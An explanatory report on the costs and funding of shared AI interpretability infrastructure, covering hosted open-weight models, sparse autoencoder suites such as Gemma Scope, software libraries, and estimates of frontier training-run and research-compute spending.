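# Paying for shared interpretability infrastructure: costs, incentives and sources of money

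## What shared interpretability infrastructure is

Interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a model's behaviour, mainly by examining the computations inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the usual way of assessing a model, which is to look only at its outputs. Work on a small model needs little more than one good graphics processor (GPU). Work on a large one needs shared interpretability infrastructure, which no single research group would build for itself. This infrastructure consists of computers that keep the model loaded and open to inspection, analysis tools trained separately for each model, software libraries, and public collections of results.

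Suppose a university group wants to test a claim about how language models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark made the claim in 2024 for LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta. In *MURANO*, Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the work on the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They recorded the model's internal state at the end of many true and many false statements, then subtracted the false average from the true average. Adding this "truth direction" to the model's state as it read false statements covered 88% of the gap between its scores for true and false. The group wants to know whether such a direction also exists in Llama 3.1 405B, which is about thirty times as large.

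The group can at least get the model, because Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and inspect them. Only the developer holds the parameters of a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude, so the group could not carry out the project on one.

Running the model is harder. At two bytes per parameter, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes. A high-end research GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the group needs eleven of them before the experiment uses any memory. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) write in *NNsight and NDIF* that a laboratory with good GPUs can manage models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that for larger models researchers must split the model across several machines and make their experimental code work across them. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, puts the practical limit for most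 academics at about 100 billion.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring under 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although far better open-weight models were available. They attribute this gap partly to inadequate infrastructure. But they build such infrastructure themselves, and researchers may have good reasons to develop a method on a small model first, so the count is stronger evidence of the gap than of its cause.

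### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each fragment of text. Software can read the activations by copying them at a chosen point while the model runs, or change them by overwriting some of the numbers and letting the rest of the computation continue.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, for example, feed Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons (single entries in the list) at one layer to 10. This flips the meaning of the model's output, such as from "truth" to "lie". Another common technique, activation patching, takes an activation from a run on one text and inserts it at the same place in a run on another, to see how the output changes.

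Researchers change activations as well as read them because reading shows only correlations. A pattern that appears whenever a model processes a false statement may have no effect on what the model does next. Researchers can test for an effect by overwriting the pattern and checking whether the model's answer changes. Reading and changing activations both require access to the model's internals while it runs, which ordinary commercial chatbot interfaces do not provide.

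### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons are poor units of explanation, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations in a more legible form. It takes a list of activations *h* and turns it into a much longer list *z*, commonly two to sixteen times as long, in which almost every entry is zero. From the few non-zero entries it then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* of the original. In the standard version, training minimises

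‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Each entry of *z* is a "feature". If training goes well, a feature responds to one recognisable thing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks in a larger SAE.

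An SAE's features come without labels. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask another language model to describe what the passages have in common (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). The descriptions vary a lot in quality. In an early test of the method on neurons, only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions predicted the neuron's behaviour well.

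A transcoder is similar in design to an SAE, but it predicts the output of one model component from that component's input instead of rebuilding the activations it was given. It also does this through a few active features. These features describe a step in the computation rather than the model's state at one point, as an SAE's do. Researchers can link transcoders across layers to trace how a model got from a question to an answer.

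Both tools are rough approximations. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced the corresponding components of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. They also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. This instability is a problem for the science, but it is also a reason to share SAEs, because two groups can compare findings feature by feature more easily if they download the same SAE than if each trains its own.

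### The four layers

**Hosted models with access to internals.** The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, keeps large open-weight models loaded and lets outside researchers read and change their activations over the internet. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among them, so the university group could run its truth experiment there. The researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer, and software sends it to the service as a list of operations. The service carries these out as the model runs and returns only the requested results. Many people can use one loaded copy because the service keeps their changes separate and never alters the model's parameters. Without this separation, each user would need their own copy, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say is the case with Garçon, an internal system at the AI company Anthropic.

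**Trained tools.** The truth experiment doesn't need an SAE, but one would help if the group finds a direction and wants to know what else is mixed into it. The group probably won't find an SAE for its model. The current example of this kind of tool is Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the set covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues count it and its predecessor as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters. Other kinds of trained tool also lag behind the largest models. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) found that earlier researchers had applied trained "lenses", which translate activations into likely next words, only to models of up to 20 billion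 parameters.

**Software libraries.** Researchers write experiments for NDIF with NNsight, which also runs on their own machines. According to Makou and colleagues, TransformerLens and NNsight expose a model's internals, SAELens supplies sparse autoencoders, and nnterp gives the same names to corresponding parts of different model families. Their own package, Murano, is built on three of these libraries. Lower-level libraries therefore have many dependants, and they need steady upkeep because some, such as TransformerLens, work only with model designs that someone has specifically added support for.

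**Public databases and interfaces.** Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up SAE features, read their descriptions and test them on new text. It holds more than five terabytes of data and lets users search over 50 million features and similar items. Its catalogue includes an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B but nothing for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Which layers are public goods

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the provider can exclude people who don't pay. Neither is true of a public good. Many people can also use a club good at once, but its provider can exclude non-members. The four layers of infrastructure differ in these two properties.

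| Layer | Present example | Does one group's use leave less for another? | Can the provider exclude non-payers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | NDIF | Yes, once the GPUs are busy | Yes, through accounts |
| Trained tools | Gemma Scope 2 | No | Not after release |
| Software libraries | NNsight | No | Not after release |
| Databases and interfaces | Neuronpedia | Data: no. Live experiments: yes | Data: not after release. Live experiments: yes |

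NDIF shares both code and GPUs. Under the terms in NDIF's *The Fabric*, anyone in the world may use the NNsight code on their own hardware, while the GPUs are for educational and research users who have an account and either a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Extra downloads of NNsight take nothing from existing users, but enough extra experiments on the same GPUs create a queue. A hosted model is therefore a club good while there is spare capacity, but the operator has to ration it when there is none.

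Neuronpedia is both a resource that can be copied and a service with limited capacity. Anyone can download its data and use its published code to run the site on their own hardware. But when a visitor types in a sentence to see which features respond, a GPU has to run the model, and that GPU time is as scarce as NDIF's.

Released weights, whether of models or SAEs, are slightly impure public goods because licences can restrict their use. According to the licence notes in *SharedSAE* (2026), recent small models in the Qwen and OLMo families carry Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, whereas the Llama and Gemma models used there carry custom licences that allow research but restrict some uses. These restrictions make little difference to most interpretability work. It matters more that developers choose whether to release weights, since an SAE becomes a public good only when its developer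 publishes it.

Shutting down a service is much easier than withdrawing something already published. Goodfire, an interpretability company, put an SAE demonstration and a programming interface for Llama 3 online, but had deprecated both by February 2026, according to a notice on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Neuronpedia still lists the SAE that Goodfire trained for Llama 3.3 70B.

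Released tools do become outdated, though. An SAE fits the model whose activations it was trained on, so Gemma 3 needed a new suite even though Gemma 2 already had one. *SharedSAE* describes an attempt to use one set of features for several models, so far with five models of about one to two billion parameters. SAEs may also fall out of favour. Feldhus and Kopf cite results in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler classifiers trained to detect one chosen concept. Hosted models and general libraries are less exposed to this risk, because a researcher who stops using SAEs still has to read and change activations.

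These differences determine which kind of funding can work for each layer. Nobody can charge for a file that everyone may copy, so a trained tool has to be funded before its release, and one round of funding is enough until the next model comes out. Nobody can charge for libraries either, but they need money every year. GPU time also needs money every year, but its operator controls access and can use quotas, memberships or fees. A database's contents can be funded like a trained tool, and its live experiments like GPU time.

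### Why training frontier models does not supply these layers

Developers spend very large sums on frontier models, the most capable or most compute-intensive models of their time, but this spending mostly doesn't produce shared interpretability infrastructure as a by-product.

A training run produces a model's parameters, but not interpretability tools such as SAEs and transcoders. Someone has to train those separately on activations collected from the finished model. Outsiders can't see a closed model's activations, because its interface only accepts and returns text. They can download an open-weight model's parameters, but few of them can run it.

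The software that developers and cloud companies use to serve models does not fill the gap either. The common serving programs let many customers share one model efficiently, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that they do not let anyone inspect or modify the model's internals. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such access conflicts with fast serving, which splits each layer's arithmetic across several GPUs and reuses stored intermediate results. Earlier systems could not record activations, decode them and change them at several layers while keeping that speed. As a result, most interpretability methods did not work in practice with realistic multi-GPU setups for models above 10 billion parameters.

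Larger models can make the problem worse. Pettyjohn and colleagues point out that the number of parameters in the usual trained lens grows with the square of the model's width (the length of its list of activations), so doubling the width makes each lens four times as large. They propose a version that grows only in proportion to width, so better methods can offset some of this growth.

Developers build interpretability tools, such as Garçon, for their own models, and researchers have trained SAEs on GPT-4, whose parameters outsiders cannot download. Bau's memo proposes letting outsiders study such models without releasing their parameters. A trusted host would run the closed model, let researchers read and change its activations remotely, and limit outgoing data so that copying the parameters would take months or years. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this technically feasible, but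 NDIF gives no access to closed models. The university group can therefore use it to study its question about truth in Llama 3.1 405B but not in GPT-4.

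## What a frontier training run costs

Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the truth experiment, cost an estimated $170 million or so, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, as cited in Visual Capitalist's *Charted*. Another reasonable method might give half as much. Including the experiments that came before the run, and the salaries of the people who did them, might give several times more. Estimates of the share of AI spending that goes to interpretability can therefore differ widely, depending on which of these costs they use.

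Most public estimates of training costs come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and the hardware behind them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes three methods. Two estimate the cost of only the final training run, which produces the released model, and the third covers the model's whole development. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, is a good worked example because its developers reported that the final run took 1,161,261 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s.

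### Amortised hardware plus energy

A company can reuse the chips it buys for a training run, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value that the chips lose during the run towards its cost. They assume that chips lose value at the rate at which newer chips improve in computing power per dollar, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. At that rate, a chip keeps roughly 72% of its value after a year.

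The calculation starts with the purchase cost per chip. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip's price by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network that connects the servers, which gives about $30,600. The next step is the chip's value when training starts, *t* years after the hardware became available:

start value = purchase cost ÷ e^(0.32 × *t*)

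If BLOOM's training began 1.6 years after A100s became available, each chip was by then worth about $18,400. The charge for the run is

hardware cost = start value × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. BLOOM's chip-hours amount to 132.6 chip-years, so the hardware cost is about $780,000.

Energy comes on top:

energy cost = chip-hours × maximum power per chip × average share of maximum power × data-centre overhead × electricity price

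Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs draw 75% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and power distribution add 25% to electricity use outside the largest companies' data centres. At an illustrative 0.8 kilowatts per chip (including its part of the server) and $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, BLOOM's electricity would have cost about $70,000. That brings the total to $850,000, in line with the $0.8 million to $0.9 million they report.

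Electricity is a small item for other models too. Across the frontier models in the study, AI chips made up 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. The depreciation rate doesn't matter much either. Raising it to 0.18 increased the estimates by 10% on average, and lowering it to 0.10 reduced them by 15%. The bigger uncertainties are what the chips cost and how many hours they ran. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the true cost of a GPU-trained model could be three or four times higher or lower than their figure. For models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips, the estimate could be off by a factor of five, because Google doesn't sell TPUs and so nobody outside the company knows what they cost.

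### Cloud rental price

The cloud method is much simpler:

cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

Cottier and colleagues estimate that training BLOOM cost $1.99 million, which implies a price of about $1.71 per hour. They use the price for a three-year commitment wherever they can, because cloud companies quoted them rates well below the public list prices. The method still tends to overstate what frontier developers pay, since most own their chips or have private deals with a cloud company.

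Few developers publish both the computing they used and what it cost, so there are few chances to check either method. One is BLOOM, a project with a €3 million grant that used 37% of its energy on the final run. If the run took the same share of the grant, it cost about $1.2 million, which is between the two estimates. The other is OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3. It cost $1.98 million based on Meta's training log, compared with a cloud estimate of $1.5 million and an amortised estimate of $700,000. Two models from before GPT-4 aren't enough to show which method is better, but they give no reason to think that the amortised method overestimates costs.

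### Full development cost

The final run comes after a lot of other work. For the full-development method, Cottier and colleagues scale up the computing cost to include experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, and then add staff:

development cost = *k* × computing cost of the final run + *N* × *f* × *w* × *T*

Here *k* is the ratio of all computing used in development to that used in the final run. *N* is the number of contributors, *f* the average fraction of their working time spent on the model, *w* their yearly pay and *T* the length of the project in years.

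Cottier and colleagues put *k* between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The median would raise BLOOM's computing cost from $850,000 to about $1.9 million. BLOOM's energy records suggest that *k* was nearer 2.7, which would raise the cost to about $2.3 million.

Staff costs were estimated for GPT-4 but not for BLOOM. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4. At a median workload of 20% of full time and median pay of $330,000 a year, including company shares, that is equivalent to 57 full-time staff and about $19 million for each year of development. All of these inputs are rough, and the 90% range for workload alone is 5% to 80%.

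Cottier and colleagues used the full-development method on four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research and engineering staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because Google listed 941 contributors and partly because TPUs are cheap for Google. Without equity, the staff range falls to 19% to 33%.

### What the 2024 study found

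The version of the study with the worked formulas covers 41 frontier models, defined as those among the ten most compute-intensive when released. The current web version, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covers 45. In both, the amortised cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. The web version gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The cloud method gave nearly the same growth rate, 2.5 or 2.6 depending on the version, but its cost estimates were about twice as high on average.

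The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single cost. GPT-4 shows how far apart the figures for one model can be.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware plus energy | $40 million |
| Final run, AI Index estimate | $79 million |
| Amortised hardware for all of development | $90 million |
| All of development, including staff | roughly $140–190 million |
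| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total development cost across the four models, so $90 million of hardware implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million. The $800 million is the relevant figure for a newcomer who has to buy the machines before training anything. It is a poor measure of what GPT-4 cost OpenAI, since the same machines could go on to train other models.

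The gap is even wider for Gemini Ultra. Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $30 million, using a production cost of about $5,000 per TPU, whereas the AI Index figure is $192 million. Any comparison between interpretability spending and the cost of Gemini Ultra can therefore vary about sixfold depending on which estimate is used.

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest final runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

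### Estimates since then

One of the most detailed recent estimates is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $490 million at rental prices of around $2 an hour. The amortised method, which usually gives a different figure, also gives $490 million. But both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, so an error there would throw off both. Epoch inferred the chip-hours from what was known about Grok 3 and from xAI's statements about how much it had scaled up, which Epoch describes as often vague.

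Grok 4 cost more than the 2024 trend implied. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million would have produced a run of about $310 million by July 2025. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the costliest run in Epoch's database month by month and finds that, after inflation, the record rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026. The 2024 trend implies a factor of about 18 over the same period. Either the cost of the most expensive runs is growing more slowly, or the database lacks estimates for some of them. Poleg warns that it has costs for only a subset of models, and the second explanation is hard to rule out because so many of the largest models are closed.

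Estimates of what OpenAI spent training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It assumed that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that OpenAI paid $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A middle case of 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour comes to about $375 million. The low end of every range gives $130 million, and the high end gives $1.2 billion.

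Outsiders usually don't know how many chips a closed model was trained on, how long the run took, how efficiently the chips worked or what price the developer paid for them. They also rarely know how much experimentation went into the model, or how many people worked on it and for how long. For the closed flagship models of 2026, the public figures are mostly for company-wide spending, so they are little help in estimating the cost of any one run.

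### Why most research compute goes elsewhere

Company-wide spending figures also show that the final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two for OpenAI and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

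| Developer | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest pays for experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic training data and models that the company never releases. A developer doesn't know beforehand which ideas will still work in a large model, and testing them all in large runs would be expensive, so it tries many in smaller runs and commits to a few. These experiments use chips less efficiently than the final run because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and machines sit idle between runs. The table shows shares of spending, so the final run's share of the computation may well be higher.

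For the Chinese companies, the total research spending comes from the accounts, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the final runs. They did this mostly by converting each model's training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. The H800, a version of the H100, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H800s needs 11.2 million GPU-hours and costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu let utilisation in the main phase of training vary from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Over those ranges, the same run costs between $12 million and $56 million.

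The exact shares are therefore uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs is for one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. OpenAI's $5 billion figure rests on documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included a forecast for the last quarter. It also includes $2 billion for research that Epoch inferred from a reported $1 billion, assuming OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years. But none of these corrections would plausibly make final runs the larger part of the total at all three companies.

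The shares are also lower than the 2024 study implies. If all development computing is 2.2 times the final run, the final run takes 45% of the total, and even at 4 times it takes 25%. Cottier and colleagues were estimating the work behind one model, using evidence from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's infrastructure, whereas Denain and Wu divide by everything a company spends on research computing, including projects that lead to no released model. The company-wide figure is therefore more useful for estimating a developer's budget, though the ratio for one model is better for estimating what it would take to build that model.

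The cost of final training runs can fall while research budgets rise. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, attracted attention with a low cost figure for its V3 model, but the figure covers only the final run. Figures like this can be accurate, because the developer knows how many GPU-hours the run took and can multiply them by a rental price. Earlier experiments are harder to assign to one model because they may have served several. MiniMax's accounts suggest that such figures can leave out most of a developer's research compute. Its final runs for all the models in Denain and Wu's sample cost about $32 million together, out of $141 million in research compute, and neither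 amount includes salaries.

Low figures may also reflect what a company learned from others. Denain and Wu point out that a developer behind the frontier can skip some exploration by reading published research, training on the outputs of leading models or simply knowing that something is possible. Such a company should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is weak. If the idea is right, a follower's cheap final run is a poor guide to what it cost to find the recipe.

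### What developers spend in a year

A single final training run is now a small part of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. The same split in 2026 would put about $25 billion into research, but OpenAI has not confirmed a split for that year.

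Epoch estimates that OpenAI had access to computing capacity equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At full capacity, those chips could supply the 246 million H100-hours used to train Grok 4 in about six days, or in about twelve if half of them kept serving customers.

The best recent accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a US share listing, which it filed in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. Internal use includes Anthropic's own staff running Claude, so not all of this is research in the ordinary sense. Anthropic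 manages its compute as one pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

For comparison, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research compute for 2025 at $4.1 billion, based on press reports. Spending has kept rising since the first half of 2026. An amended filing put compute and infrastructure spending at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The third quarter alone therefore accounts for nearly $10 billion, about half of it for short-term capacity that costs considerably more than Anthropic's long-term contracts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the annual growth in total compute spending at a factor of four for Anthropic and three for OpenAI. Both are faster than the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues found for final runs, although the periods differ and the company totals include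 serving customers.

### One per cent of what?

A developer's spending on interpretability, say $5 million a year on compute, can usefully be compared with the cost of one final training run or with its yearly spending on research compute.

| Denominator | Amount | One per cent of it | $5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run | $490 million | $4.9 million | 1.0% |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | $50 million | 0.1% |
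| OpenAI's research compute, 2025 (projected) | $9 billion | $90 million | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, first half of 2026, doubled | at least $11.9 billion | at least $119 million | at most 0.04% |

An advocate could say that this developer spends one per cent of the cost of a frontier model on interpretability, a critic could say that it spends less than a tenth of one per cent of its research compute budget, and both could be right. The choice of total also matters within a single company. OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million in 2024, so one per cent of that was $5 million, while one per cent of its spending on research compute was $50 million.

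The cost of the final run is the natural comparison for tools that have to be rebuilt for each new model, such as a suite of sparse autoencoders, because it shows how much they would add to the price of the model they explain. Yearly research compute is the better comparison for judging a developer's priorities, because interpretability competes for chips with all the developer's other experiments as well as the final run. It also covers a fixed period, so a yearly budget can be compared with it directly. A $5 million yearly budget is one per cent of spending on final runs if the developer does one $500 million run a year, but half a per cent if it does two.

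Salaries can also distort the result, because interpretability budgets often include them while every denominator in the table leaves them out. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in full, staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost, so including staff would make the denominator 1.4 to 2 times as large. An interpretability team whose cost, including salaries, equals 1% of a model's development computing cost would equal about 0.5% to 0.7% of its full development cost.

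## What interpretability infrastructure costs to build and run

An outside group would need roughly $0.5 million to $3 million, including staff, to reproduce Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's first large suite of interpretability tools. Renting enough GPUs to keep Llama 3.1 405B loaded for a year costs roughly $0.4 million to $0.6 million, excluding staff. Both figures are estimates based on late-2026 market prices. Google has published how much computing and storage Gemma Scope took, but not what it spent.

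### Training the first Gemma Scope

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, the predecessor of Google's Gemma 3 models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, trained at three points in every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and in a few layers of the 27-billion one. Most come in several versions that allow more or fewer active features, which brings the total to over 2,000.

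There are two published figures for the computing this took. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, while Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of GPT-3's. A standard approximation makes it possible to compare them:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which gives 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²², close to the first result. The 15% share leaves out the compute used for the larger model whose outputs Gemma 2 9B learned from, and would be lower if that were included.

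The same approximation works for a single SAE, whose parameter count is about 2 × model width × number of features. The activations of Gemma 2 9B are 3,584 numbers long, so an SAE with 131,072 features has about 940 million parameters. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations for such an SAE in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips, using 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. At that pace, training takes about a day. Google needed SAEs of this size at 126 sites in the 9B model, with about five versions at each site. Together, these SAEs account for nearly half of the suite's compute.

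The dollar cost depends on the price of renting chips, which varies a lot. In one week of October, H100 transactions were at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius lists the H100 at $4.50 an hour (*AI Cloud pricing*). Denain and Wu's formula for converting a model's training FLOP into dollars also works for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

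Running 6.4 × 10²² FLOP at 25% to 50% utilisation takes 36,000 to 72,000 H100-hours, which costs about $100,000 to $320,000 at $2.74 to $4.50 an hour. The high figure is less than 0.1% of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run.

A group that can tolerate interruptions could pay less. Nebius offers H100s from $0.79 an hour if it can take them back when other customers want them. This works for an SAE training run, which can restart from a saved checkpoint, but not for a service that has to stay online.

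### Storing the activations

An SAE learns from activations, so someone has to run the language model over billions of tokens and either save what it computes or use it immediately. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes, or 22.5 petabytes. The volume for one site is

bytes = tokens × model width × bytes per number

At four bytes per number, 8 billion tokens in the 9B model take up 115 terabytes, close to the reported 100 tebibytes. Halving the precision would halve the volume.

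The cost then depends on how long the data stays on disk:

storage cost = terabytes × price per terabyte-month × months

Cloud storage at an assumed $5 to $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $110,000 to $450,000 a month for the full 22.5 petabytes. Total spending on storage would exceed spending on compute after one week to three months, depending on which prices apply. Three months of storage would cost $340,000 to $1.4 million. The $5 price may be too low, because training one SAE on the 9B model without waiting for data requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. Lieberum and colleagues built servers that fed the same data to several training jobs at once so that each job didn't have to read the disks separately.

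Gemma Scope estimates that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them. At cloud prices, that saving disappears for Gemma 2 9B. Running the model once over 8 billion tokens takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs $220 to $730. Storing the activations from a single site for one month costs $570 to $2,300. Google owns its disks and presumably pays far less than a cloud customer, and its generation runs may have been slower than this calculation assumes.

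An outside group could therefore avoid much of the storage bill by running the 9B model again for each of the 126 sites and training all the SAEs for that site together. Generating the activations this way would cost about $28,000 to $92,000. Lieberum and colleagues accept that generating activations as needed makes sense when disk space is short or researchers know all their settings in advance. They stored theirs so that they could retrain any SAE at any time.

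### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, an interpretability suite for all five sizes of Gemma 3. The company says that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters, but does not give the total compute used.

The parameter count gives a rough lower estimate. If each parameter was trained on 8 billion tokens, as most in the first suite were, training 1 trillion parameters took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. That much compute costs about $74,000 to $240,000 at the same rental prices and utilisation.

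The true parameter count is probably well above 1 trillion. Based on the tools listed in Google DeepMind's technical paper, the SAEs and transcoders covering every layer of the five base models total about 3.5 trillion parameters, including about 1 trillion for the 27B model's SAEs alone. At 3.5 trillion, the compute would cost up to $850,000. Google also trained versions for the chat models, but started these from the finished base-model SAEs, which makes training faster.

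Storing 110 petabytes would cost $550,000 to $2.2 million a month at the same assumed prices, but Google DeepMind doesn't say whether it held all of the data at once. With 8 billion tokens and four bytes per number, one set of activations for the five base models would take up about 80 petabytes, half of it for the 27B model. The chat models need separate activations, which could explain the rest. The 110 petabytes could therefore be the total saved over the whole project. A team that worked through the models one at a time, deleting each set before starting the next, would need to store only about 40 petabytes at once.

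Storing 40 petabytes for one month at $5 per terabyte per month costs $200,000, while storing 110 petabytes for three months at $20 per terabyte per month costs $6.6 million. Storage is the most uncertain cost of a suite and the one that careful scheduling can reduce most.

### Tools that span several layers

An ordinary SAE or transcoder deals with one layer. A cross-layer transcoder reads the model's state at each layer and predicts the effect on that layer and every later one, which helps researchers follow a computation through the model. Each layer's features therefore need a separate set of output weights for every layer they can affect. For a model with *L* layers, the number of sets is

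*L* × (*L* + 1) ÷ 2

A cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, needs 351 sets of output weights, compared with 26 for a full set of single-layer transcoders. One for the 27B model, which has 62 layers, would need 1,953. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples both the parameters and the computation. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. It also trained crosscoders, a related tool, for every model size, but on only four layers of each.

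Sparse kernels, which are low-level programs that fetch and add up only the output weights of active features, can reduce the arithmetic. In a tool with 262,144 features, perhaps 100 are active on a given token, but ordinary matrix multiplication still processes the zeros for all the others. Google DeepMind says that with sparse kernels, the arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square, so the team had to split the parameters across many chips.

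It isn't clear how much the kernels saved in practice, and the technical paper gives no measured saving. The kernels work best when the number of active features is fixed in advance, but the released tools use a design in which it varies. According to an appendix to the paper, the team typically trained multi-layer tools with a fixed number and converted them afterwards, and found no benefit in extending the kernels to the released design at this scale.

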